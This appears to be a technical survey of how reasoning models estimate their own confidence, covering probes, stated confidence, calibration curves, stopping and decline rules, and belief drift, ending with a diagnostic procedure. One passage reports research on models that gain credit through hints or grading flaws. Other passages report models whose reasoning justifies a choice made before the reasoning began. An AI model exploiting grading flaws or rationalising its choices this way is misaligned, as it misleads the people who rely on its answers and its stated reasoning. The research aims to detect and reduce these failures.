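Researchers estimate the chance that a model will reach the right answer by running it several times from the same point in its reasoning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) typically uses 8 or 16 continuations and takes the share that reach the right answer. This takes too much compute for everyday use, but it provides labels for training and checking signals that need less compute.

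The expected score from continuing depends on more than the chance of ending right, because the model may also decline later. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3, and declining scores 0. A chain has a 50% chance of ending right, and by the end the model will be either 95% or 5% sure of its answer. If it must then answer, the expected score from continuing is −1. If it can decline when it is only 5% sure, the expected score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, before any penalty for computation. A decline rule that assumes the model will always answer at the end therefore makes it decline too early.

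### Signals from a single chain

A designer can estimate these chances from several signals, which need different kinds of access.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra computation at each checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial answer | a way to interrupt the reasoning and insert text | a few dozen tokens |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | the same, plus token probabilities | none beyond the trial answer |
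| Stated confidence | text only, plus a way to interrupt if asking midway | a short prompt and reply |
| Probe | the model's internal values | very little, after training on labelled chains |
| Wording of the reasoning | the full text of the chain | little for word counts, more if a second model reads the chain |

Researchers often rate a signal by its AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has 1.

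The software gets a trial answer by copying the chain so far and using budget forcing to make the model answer from the copy, while the original chain continues unchanged. Zhou and colleagues do this every 512 tokens and allow at most 48 tokens for the answer. A trial answer has no score of its own, but the software can check whether the answer changes from one trial to the next. Dynasor, one of the methods compared in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), stops when the same answer appears three times in a row.

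Interrupting a model can produce an answer that the work so far doesn't support, or more reasoning instead of an answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026) found that some small models, when cut off very early, kept reasoning in the answer section. Making the model fill in an answer box prevents this, but accuracy on one maths benchmark was higher without the box, because the models often left the last part of the calculation for the answer section.

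How soon trial answers become informative depends on the questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, throughout their reasoning to get trial answers. On a benchmark of mostly recall questions, the trial answers usually matched the model's final answer from the start. On graduate-level science questions, they began near chance and improved gradually.

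A trial answer can be scored from the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, their product is 0.432. Taking the cube root, about 0.76, keeps longer answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. DEER, another method in the same comparison as Dynasor, stops when its confidence in a trial answer exceeds 0.95.

This score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, scored the same answers after different prompts, using five open models and four sets of questions. The average score was 0.149 and the AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question, compared with 0.732 and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The models had not reasoned at length first, so the effect may differ in size within a long chain of reasoning. A designer should still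 use the same prompt at every checkpoint and when calibrating.

Stated confidence requires the least access to the model, because the software only has to ask for a number. The number's meaning depends on when the software asks. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that confidence before reasoning can only refer to the chance of solving the question, while confidence after answering should refer to that particular answer. They trained models to give both numbers, using the share of several attempts that succeeded as the label for the first and whether the answer was right as the label for the second. In the middle of a chain of reasoning, the number could have either meaning, so the prompt has to specify one.

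*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) asked two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for their confidence before and after they answered. On maths questions, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79 and its expected calibration error fell from 0.19 to 0.11. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.29, but Claude's rose from 0.34 to 0.47. Asking after the answer usually helps, but a designer can't assume it will for a given model and type of question.

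A designer with access to token probabilities can get a finer score from the same request. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that averages over the digits the model might write after "0.", weighting each digit by its probability and treating it as the middle of its range. If the model gives an 8 a probability of 60% and a 9 a probability of 40%, the score is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89. Even a finer score may measure something other than the chance that the answer is right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Kumaran that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer or abstain far better than it predicts whether the answer will be right.

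A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each token. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. The designer sets the weights by training the probe on reasoning chains with known results, and the labels determine what it estimates. The labels should record whether the trial answer at each checkpoint was right if the probe is meant to estimate present correctness, or whether the chain's final answer was right if it is meant to estimate eventual correctness, as the probe in *Knowing When to Quit* does.

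Hidden states contain some information about whether the final answer will be correct very early in the reasoning. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758 after 48 tokens, in chains that had not yet stated an answer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.787 after the first reasoning step, though from only 89 examples. These predictions may mostly reflect how hard the question is.

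A probe can be well calibrated overall and still miss the cases that matter most for declining, those in which more work is useless. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on the final results of a model with 8 billion parameters, then examined the chains that had ended wrong. The probe gave a final score of at least 0.5 to 47% of the chains that had stayed recoverable throughout, meaning that fresh continuations could still reach the right answer. It gave a score that high to 81% of the chains that had become unrecoverable at a single step, and it did about as badly on chains that had been unrecoverable from the start.

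Probes may also work less well on chains longer than those they were trained on. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found this for probes that estimate how far a chain has progressed, rather than whether it is right.

Some stopping rules count words such as "maybe", because the wording of the reasoning can also reveal uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues had a second model mark where chains backtracked, reconsidered or reached a sudden realisation. Such moments appeared almost only in responses where a probe also detected a large shift in the likely answer, although the evidence was mixed on whether the moment and the shift happened at the same step. The absence of such wording is less informative. On the recall questions, the probe could predict the final answer well before the second model could find any sign of it in the text. Word counts also fail if the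 service hides the chain or shows only a summary.

### How the signals compare

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these signals on 347,496 responses from six open models to questions in medicine, law, finance, maths and general reasoning. The comparison tested how well each signal predicted whether a finished response was right.

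| Signal | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Simple probe, applied step by step | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| Token-probability statistics | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Network that reads hidden states from all steps | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Classifier that reads the text | 0.672 | 0.160 |

None of these signals ranks answers well. Even the text classifier scores a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time. The differences in AUROC are small compared with the variation between models, so the order of the best three could easily change. The poor calibration of stated confidence is a clearer result. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes did better than stated confidence in all three domains it tested.

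Subhnil and colleagues tested only hard maths problems, and their probe reached a much higher AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the chain backtracked, reached 0.77 on the same 8-billion-parameter model. In both studies, hidden states added little or nothing to the information in the text, so a designer who can read the chain but not the hidden states may not lose much. The gap between 0.67 and 0.81 is also a reason to test signals on the questions the system will actually receive.

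Calibration error can't replace the AUROC in such a test. As Finlay and colleagues note, a signal that gives every answer the same score, equal to the average accuracy, looks perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Thought calibration

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, use probes to detect when more reasoning has stopped being useful. They split the chain into steps at paragraphs that contain "wait" or "but", average the hidden states within each step, and compress the average to 256 numbers. A linear probe turns these into a probability, which they smooth over ten steps. They built three versions:

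- The correctness version estimates whether a trial answer would be right.
- The consistency version estimates whether a trial answer would match the one the model would give after using its full budget.
- The novelty version looks for steps that attempt an answer but add nothing new.

The method chooses a stopping threshold by starting with a strict value and relaxing it gradually. At each value, it tests whether the error on a separate set of questions is still convincingly below a chosen limit, and it keeps the last value that passes. Of 1,000 difficult maths and science questions, 500 were used for training the probes, 450 for choosing thresholds and 50 for testing.

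On the 50 test questions, the method used up to 60% fewer reasoning tokens with little effect on accuracy. On three other benchmarks, it saved at most 20%, and in the worst case it was only as efficient as a fixed token limit. The guarantee on errors holds only if new questions resemble those used to choose the threshold. The correctness version was overconfident in both settings, which Wu and colleagues attribute to questions that the model could not solve with any budget. The consistency version was better calibrated and worked better on the other benchmarks, even though its training did not require the right answers.

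A high consistency score means that more work is unlikely to change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. The method tended to stop earliest on problems that the model could not solve even with its full budget. Stopping early saves tokens, but the model still gives a wrong answer. A rule that can decline in those cases needs a separate estimate of whether the current answer is right.

### Combining confidence over several steps

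One confident trial answer is weak evidence that the reasoning has settled. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that decides when to stop from the confidence of a single step. It scored 44% on hard maths problems, compared with 55% for full reasoning. Their own method, TRACE, uses the trial answers from the last five steps. For each candidate answer, it calculates the share of steps that produced that answer and the model's average confidence at those steps, based on how concentrated the token probabilities were. It combines the two into a score, with weights such as 0.7 and 0.3, and stops when the highest score exceeds 0.8.

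Suppose the last five trial answers are 42, 42, 17, 42 and 42, with confidences of 0.90, 0.80, 0.97, 0.85 and 0.90. A rule that stops at any confidence above 0.95 would stop at the third step and answer 17. TRACE gives 42 a share of 0.8 and an average confidence of 0.86. The combined score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.86 = 0.82, so TRACE stops after the fifth step and answers 42.

Across five maths benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, TRACE used 30% fewer tokens than full reasoning, and accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.3%. DEER used 26% fewer tokens and had an accuracy of 76.3%. The trial answers made up only about 2% of TRACE's tokens.

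TRACE can still stop on a wrong answer if the model keeps repeating it, since all five trial answers come from one chain. A score of 0.82 doesn't mean the answer has an 82% chance of being right.

### Turning a score into a probability

Isotonic regression converts scores into probabilities using held-out questions, which the designer did not use to build the signal. It fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. It sorts the questions by score and calculates the share of right answers at each score. Wherever the share falls from one score to the next, it pools the two groups, and it repeats this until the share never falls. The table shows an invented example with 300 questions.

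| Raw score | Questions | Right answers | Share right | Recalibrated probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 40 | 14 | 35% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 50 | 26 | 52% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 42 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 84 | 84% | 84% |

The groups at 0.6 and 0.7 are out of order, so the procedure pools them into one group with 56 right answers out of 100. With λ = 3 and d = 0, the one-shot answer threshold is 75%. A model that treated the raw scores as probabilities would answer at both 0.8 and 0.9 and earn 24 points on these questions. With the recalibrated probabilities, it would answer only at 0.9 and earn 36.

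The curve is only as reliable as the data near the threshold. Getting 42 right out of 60 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 82%, so the designer would need more questions to be confident that a score of 0.8 is too low. With little data, temperature scaling may be better, and Subhnil and colleagues apply it to their probe. It fits a single number and divides the logarithm of the odds by it. If that number is 2, a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Temperature scaling can only make all the scores more extreme or all of them less extreme, so it can't correct a more complicated distortion.

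Some policies need only the ranking. If human reviewers can handle 30% of the questions, the system can send them the 90 questions with scores of 0.5 or 0.6. If the operator sets an error penalty instead, the system needs the recalibrated probabilities, and in the example it would decline 200 questions. If the questions become harder, a system that declines a fixed share will still answer 70% of them, while one with an error penalty will decline more, provided its probabilities remain accurate.

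### Why each reasoning length needs its own curve

The same score can mean different things after 1,000 tokens and after 4,000, because the chains still running at 4,000 are mostly on hard questions. Zhou and colleagues found that, in a 7-billion-parameter model working on difficult maths problems, the accuracy of trial answers among unfinished chains fell by 4.4 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept running improved, which added 20.0 points, but many chains with right answers finished and left the group, which subtracted 24.4.

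Suppose that, among chains with a score of 0.8, the current answer is right in 170 of 200 cases at 1,000 tokens (85%) and in 44 of 80 cases at 4,000 tokens (55%). A single curve for both lengths would give a 76% chance of success (214 of 280), which is high enough to answer at either length. But answering at 4,000 tokens would lose an average of 0.8 per question.

Curves for eventual correctness also depend on how much of the budget is left. A chain that needs 3,000 more tokens may well succeed if it has 4,000 left, but will probably fail if it has 1,000. If budgets vary between questions, the designer has to account for both the tokens used and the tokens left.

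The stopping rule affects which chains reach later checkpoints. If the designer lowers the answer threshold at 1,000 tokens, more promising chains will stop there, and the chains that reach 4,000 tokens will be worse on average. The designer should therefore fit each curve only to chains that the rule would have allowed to get that far, and refit the later curves after changing an earlier threshold. If there are too few chains at some lengths, the designer can combine neighbouring lengths. All the checkpoints from one question should stay together in either the fitting data or the test data. Otherwise the designer will test the curves on questions used to fit them, and the curves will look more accurate than they are.

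## Why longer reasoning tends to end in an answer

A model is usually more confident in its leading answer late in a chain of reasoning than at the start. If the stopping rule uses a fixed confidence threshold for answering, the model will therefore answer more questions and decline fewer the longer it reasons. Some of this rise in confidence comes from good reasoning. A designer needs to know how much, because confidence that rises for other reasons makes the model answer questions it should decline.

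### Why confidence should rise

Suppose a reasoner thinks two answers, A and B, are equally likely, then runs a check that points to the true answer 80% of the time. If the check points to A, belief in A rises to 80%. If it points to B, belief in A falls to 20%. The two results are equally likely, so the average belief in A after the check is still 50%. This is an example of the martingale property, which means that a rational reasoner's expected future belief equals its present belief. If the reasoner expected the check to make it surer of A on average, it would already have reason to be surer of A.

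Confidence in the leading answer, by contrast, rises from 50% before the check to 80% after it, whichever answer the check favors. A reasoner with an answer threshold of 75% therefore always declines before the check and answers after it. This switch is not a mistake, because those answers are right 80% of the time.

The rise comes from convexity. If p is the belief in A, confidence in the leading answer is the larger of p and 1 − p, which graphs as a V with its lowest point at 50%. Spreading beliefs out along the V without changing their average can raise average confidence but never lower it. The table applies the same 80% check to three starting beliefs.

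| Belief in A before | If the check points to A | If it points to B | Average belief in A | Average confidence in the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 90.3% | 36.8% | 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 69.2% | 90% | 90% |

In the last row, A leads whatever the check finds, so average confidence stays at 90%. Average confidence rises only when the check might change which answer leads. In the four-check example, average confidence in the leading answer rises from 50% to 65% after the first check, stays there after the second, and reaches 69.8% after the third. Accuracy equals average confidence at each step. After three checks, the leading answer is right on 89.6% of the tractable questions and 50% of the intractable ones. There are equally many of each, so overall accuracy is 69.8%.

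### Two signs of harmful drift

Harmful drift has two symptoms. One is confidence that outruns accuracy, so that the gap between them widens as the chain gets longer. The other is an update that an observer could have predicted from the starting belief. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, give the formal condition. If θₙ is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers after n steps, then for any number of further steps k,

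E[θₙ₊ₖ | everything up to step n] = θₙ

A model that starts at 70% for A and ends, on average, at 80% violates this.

But updates can be predictable even when the reasoning is sound. Suppose a model starts at 60% on statements that are true 80% of the time and at 40% on statements that are true 20% of the time, then reasons its way to the correct answer on every one. Its beliefs rise by 20 points on average in the first group and fall by 20 in the second, so the starting belief predicts the update. This happens because the starting beliefs were too close to 50%. A designer should therefore check the accuracy of the final answers as well as whether the updates are predictable.

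### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured how well starting beliefs predict updates. They had six models reason step by step about three kinds of question: forecasts of events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. A separate model, GPT-4o, read each chain and estimated the probability of one of the two possible outcomes after every step. He and colleagues then fitted the line

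Δb = β₁ · b_prior + β₀ + ε

where b_prior is the earlier belief, Δb is the change in belief, β₀ is a constant and ε is the error. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which they call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, a belief of 80% gains 6 points more per step, on average, than a belief of 20%.

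The entrenchment score was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought setups (six models, three prompts and three kinds of question), and statistically significant in 48 of those. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong made almost no difference. The three negative scores all came from paper decisions under a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing belief. That prompt should have raised the score, so the score may reflect something besides entrenchment.

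He and colleagues also compared the Martingale Score with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower Brier scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The forecasting setups with higher Martingale Scores had worse Brier scores. The fitted Brier score is slightly better than 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0 and worse than 0.25 at 0.04. They did not find this link for paper decisions, which they attribute to noise in the decisions. The forecasting link does not rule out that reasoning does some good, and across the experiments beliefs moved slightly towards the truth on average.

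The main weakness is that the judge, GPT-4o, could see the whole chain when it filled in the beliefs, although the prompt told it to rate each step using only that step and the ones before it. If the ending influences the early ratings, even a perfect reasoner gets a positive score. Suppose the true belief starts at 50% on every question and ends at 70% or 30%, equally often. A judge who has seen the ending might rate the start at 55% when the belief ends at 70% and at 45% when it ends at 30%. The 55% beliefs then rise by 15 points and the 45% beliefs fall by 15, which looks like entrenchment. Two human raters and three other models mostly agreed with GPT-4o's ratings, but they did the task in the same way, so their agreement doesn't rule out this bias.

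The six models are also old, and only DeepSeek-R1 learned to produce long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded outputs more likely). It showed the least entrenchment. The study is therefore fair evidence of drift in prompted step-by-step reasoning from 2024 and early 2025, but weak evidence about current reasoning models.

### Many looks at a noisy score

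A stopping rule can produce overconfident answers even if the model's beliefs don't drift. Suppose a rule checks the score of a wrong answer 20 times, and each time noise has a 5% chance of pushing the score over the answer threshold. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false crossing is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 50 checks it is 92%. To keep the overall chance at 5% over 20 checks, the designer would need a threshold that noise has only a 0.26% chance of crossing at each check.

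If a system can stop only by answering, it answers whenever noise pushes its score above the answer threshold. If it can also decline, some of those runs end without an answer because the score falls below a decline threshold first. For example, if noise has a 5% chance of pushing the score past each threshold at every check, the system answers 44% of the time over 20 checks and declines 44% of the time.

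The score at the moment of stopping is also too high, because the rule stops when noise has pushed the score up. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right throughout the reasoning, and its score fluctuates around 60%. A rule that stops at 80% will then give a confidence of at least 80% to answers that are right 60% of the time.

A calibrated probability doesn't have this weakness. If A and B start at 50:50 and A is false, the likelihood ratio of A to B has an expected value of 1, even if the rule stops at the first crossing. The ratio therefore reaches 19, which corresponds to 95% confidence in A, in at most one case in 19 (about 5%), however often the rule checks it.

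The arithmetic of repeated looks is certain, but how much it matters in real chains is conjecture. Checkpoints in one chain share most of their text, so their errors are far from independent, and the true error rate for 20 looks should lie between 5% and 64%.

### Building on an early guess

A model's early guess stays in the text it is continuing, so the guess can shape the reasoning meant to test it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call this hypothesis lock-in. In their account, the model settles on a hypothesis, writes reasoning that tends to agree with it, and then judges its confidence by how consistent that reasoning looks. Under these assumptions, longer reasoning raises the model's confidence, but the answer is correct only if the first guess was correct.

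The study's data give little support to the idea of lock-in. It used 47 trick questions and made 1,368 requests to two models, of which 574 produced a usable answer and confidence. The models may have been most likely to omit a usable number when they were unsure. Only Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, has results for more than one reasoning budget. Between no reasoning and the heaviest budget, its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while its average confidence rose from about 95% to 98%. The model was badly overconfident throughout, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy halved as it reasoned more, which is the opposite of what lock-in predicts.

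Hiremath and Hiremath also report that calibration was best at the heaviest budget, with an expected calibration error of 0.015. That figure can't be right under their own definition, because calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.245 at that budget. The hypothesis may still be true of some models, but it remains a conjecture.

There is better evidence that a model's own answers can shift its beliefs. Kim and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer a multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. Averaged over many runs, the probabilities of the options should have stayed constant, but they moved noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then steadied. Putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt at the start removed most of the movement.

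Self-conditioning causes drift in lists of bare answers, but it is less clear whether it does so in chains of reasoning. In this experiment, the drift stopped early instead of growing with length. Models can also recover from a bad premise, as a small model usually did after Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a false correction into its reasoning.

### Rewards and budgets that accept only answers

Many training schemes give a reasoning model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. That sets both λ and d to 0, so a model that learns to maximise this reward has no reason to decline. How much this incentive contributes to the tendency to answer is still conjecture.

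In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on a mix of complete questions and questions with a missing premise, and rewarded them for declining the incomplete ones. The share of incomplete test questions that the models declined rose from 18.6% to 52.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and from 21.1% to 63.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. But prompting the original models to check for missing information first worked about as well, raising the shares to 52.7% and 65.8%. The models may therefore have answered incomplete questions partly because nobody had told them that declining was acceptable.

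The simplest suspected cause is budget forcing, which by design turns every unfinished chain into an answer when the budget runs out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* indicates how many chains this could affect. In its tests, five open models attempted 1,000 maths problems that had no valid answer, for example because a key number was missing. Although the prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" to such problems, they declined only 18% to 52% of them. In a further 31% to 54% of cases, they reached the 10,000-token limit without a conclusion.

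The same work tested cutting such chains short. During the reasoning, a probe estimated how likely the question was to be unanswerable, and a high estimate triggered an intervention. The full intervention ended the reasoning and added an instruction not to assume anything the question didn't state. A reduced version only ended the reasoning. Both versions were tested on 284 unanswerable problems.

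| Model | Intervention | Declined | Made-up answer | No conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | none | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| | stop only | 26.1% | 33.4% | 40.5% |
| | stop and instruct | 60.9% | 15.7% | 23.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | none | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| | stop only | 43.5% | 35.2% | 21.3% |
| | stop and instruct | 73.9% | 14.8% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
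| | stop only | 59.2% | 30.3% | 10.6% |
| | stop and instruct | 75.3% | 12.4% | 12.3% |

Stopping alone turned some unfinished chains into declines and others into made-up answers, so an early stop can cause a model to make up an answer even when the original prompt allows it to decline. With the instruction added, made-up answers fell below their original level in all three models, and accuracy on answerable problems changed by at most 2.4 percentage points.

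### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Some models write in their reasoning that information is missing, then give a definite answer. Gu and colleagues measured this by having a language model read each chain of reasoning and record whether the model being tested had recognised the gap. They drew the incomplete questions from several sources, including AbstentionBench, a benchmark of questions that a model should decline.

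| Result on incomplete questions | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not notice the gap | 54.7% | 47.1% |
| Noticed, but did not decline | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Noticed and declined | 18.6% | 21.1% |

Each model declined only about 40% of the questions in which it had detected the gap. Even so, failing to detect a gap was more common than detecting one and not declining. If each model had declined every time it detected a gap, it would still have mishandled about half of the incomplete questions.

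Gu and colleagues then trained the models to write a judgment on whether a question was answerable before starting to solve it, and to stop at once if it was not, a method they call Judge-Then-Solve. The models now declined more than 99% of the questions where they detected the gap. This follows fairly directly from the format, since the training rewarded them for stopping after a negative judgment. Overall, the DeepSeek model now declined 88.5% of incomplete questions and the Qwen model 72.4%, both higher than before. On complete questions, the share answered correctly fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen, partly because the models now declined some questions they could have answered.

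A model may recognize only weakly that a question is unanswerable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* interrupted failed reasoning chains at many points and asked for an answer. A correct "I don't know" appeared at least once in 19% to 47% of chains that had ended in a made-up answer, and in 53% to 85% of chains that never reached a conclusion. But with enough interruptions, an occasional "I don't know" is likely. At a typical interruption, the failed chains declined only 6% to 37% of the time, compared with 70% to 87% for chains that went on to decline correctly.

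The models could also explain what was wrong with the question in 81% to 99% of the failed cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt revealed that the question was unanswerable by asking why. Together, the results suggest that many models detect missing information only weakly and intermittently, often not strongly enough to change the final answer.

### Premature confidence

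Reasoning may carry a model towards an answer, but in some chains the answer seems to be there from the start. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut each chain at eleven evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they sampled several trial answers and recorded the share that matched the full chain's answer. They called a chain progressively confident if this share rose steadily and prematurely confident if it didn't. The dividing line was a rank correlation of 0.4 between the share and the position in the chain.

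Another model, o3-mini, then checked reasoning chains from two 32-billion-parameter models for logical flaws such as contradictions and unsupported conclusions.

| Question set | Flaws per chain, premature | Flaws per chain, progressive | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 | 1.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 1.1 |
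| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

The contrast is large on the common-sense questions and slight on science and multi-step reasoning. On the common-sense questions, it also appears among correct answers, so it isn't just due to wrong answers having worse reasoning. Among those correct answers, 12.5% of the premature chains contained a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the progressive ones, with a slightly higher dividing line between the two groups. In one chain, the model argued that a character would probably like option D, then answered A. Its trial answers had agreed with A at least 92% of the time from the first step.

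The label "premature" covers more than early certainty. A rank correlation measures only whether agreement with the final answer rises, so a chain whose trial answers match it 30% of the time throughout is treated the same as one whose trial answers match it 95% of the time throughout. Agreement can also be high and flat because the question is easy and the model knows the answer.

Gai and colleagues used the measure in reinforcement learning. They sampled ten trial answers at each of six points in a chain and recorded the share that was correct. They multiplied the six shares by the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, added the results and subtracted a multiple of the total from the chain's training signal. Shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 give a total of −0.69, so that chain gets a bonus. A chain that is correct 95% of the time at every point gets a total of 0 and no bonus.

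The largest gain was on a hard version of Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with 3 billion parameters solved 61.1% of the puzzles after this training, compared with 19.1% after standard training. On an easier version, it solved 81.4%, compared with 79.2%. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 71.7% to 77.5% on science questions. On a 30-problem mathematics contest, with 64 attempts at each problem, a smaller model solved 13 problems (43.3%) instead of 11 (36.7%).

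Less early commitment explains only part of the Countdown gain. The signal also rewards chains with wrong final answers if their trial answers are correct late in the reasoning. When Gai and colleagues applied it only to chains with correct final answers, the gain was 24 points instead of 42. The method requires known correct answers and does not reward declining. It also favours chains that reach the correct answer late, which may give a stopping rule fewer chances to save tokens.

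Knowing when an answer formed can still help expose a shortcut. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) created cases where small models got credit only because of a hint or a grading flaw. Answers that depended on such a shortcut usually showed high confidence early, while confidence in the others rose gradually. On maths problems, agreement among sampled trial answers separated the two groups with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the type of shortcut. The models' stated confidence did worse than chance for two of the three types.

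### Drifting towards a choice or defending one

These findings are in tension with the idea that long chains drift. If the model has already chosen, the chain is a rationalisation of that choice, and its length can't have produced the answer.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for this in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They trained a probe to predict, from a model's hidden states alone, whether the model would call a tool (an outside program it can use). The probe was often right, sometimes before the model had generated any reasoning tokens. When they pushed the hidden states in the direction the probe had identified, the choice flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often included a justification for the new choice.

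On harder questions, however, the answer seems to form during the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast a probe of the hidden states and a reader of the text improved at predicting the final answer as DeepSeek-R1 reasoned. A large difference means the hidden states contained the choice before the text showed it. The difference was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on graduate-level science. On the recall questions, early prediction also worked better for larger models, probably because they know more of the answers.

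Being able to read an answer from a model doesn't always mean the model has decided on it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a similar test that did not find early commitment, though it used a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, and a probe that read only 64 tokens at a time. Just before the model first mentioned an option that it would later reject, the probe picked out that option 79% of the time and the eventual answer only 30% of the time, so it was apparently detecting what the model was about to write.

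Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide evidence that a model's reasoning affects its beliefs. They had two models reason several times about the same case, such as whether a player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf, and then sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a case's estimates depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. If the reasoning had only defended a fixed belief, the estimates should have differed little from one piece of reasoning to another.

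A model sometimes chooses before it reasons and sometimes changes its belief during the chain, and which of these happens seems to depend largely on the difficulty of the question. If the model has already chosen, a checkpoint halfway through comes too late, so the decision to decline has to come before the reasoning, as in Judge-Then-Solve. Checkpoints are more useful when belief changes during the chain, because they can detect the change.

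### A diagnostic to run

A designer can find out which pattern a system follows with saved chains and short trial answers.

1. Collect at least 200 questions with known answers and 100 that lack necessary information. Tell the model that it may reply "I don't know", and let it finish every chain with no stopping rule in force.
2. Cut each chain at 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of its length. Sample ten trial answers from each cut with the same prompt. For 300 chains, this takes 33,000 short replies.
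3. At each cut, find the most common trial answer to each question with a known answer. Compare its average share of the ten samples with how often it is right.
4. Pick one possible answer per question in advance, such as "yes" or option A, and test whether its share at 0% predicts how much that share changes by 100%. Use five of the samples at 0% as the starting belief and the other five to calculate the change. Otherwise chance errors in the starting belief will hide some of the drift.
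5. On the incomplete questions, compare how often the model declines at each cut with how often it declines at the end.

Tracking the chain's eventual answer in steps 3 and 4 is a mistake. Agreement with that answer must be close to 100% at the last cut, so it will usually rise even if nothing is wrong.

Suppose step 3 gives these invented results:

| Position in the chain | Average share for the leading answer | Leading answer is right | Gap |
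| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| 50% | 74% | 66% | 8 points |
| 100% | 93% | 68% | 25 points |

Over the first half of the chain, confidence rises by 22 points and accuracy by 18, so the added confidence is mostly justified. Over the second half, confidence rises by another 19 points but accuracy by only 2. With λ = 3 and d = 0, answering every question at the end would lose an average of 0.28 per question, yet a rule that treated the shares as probabilities would answer nearly all of them.

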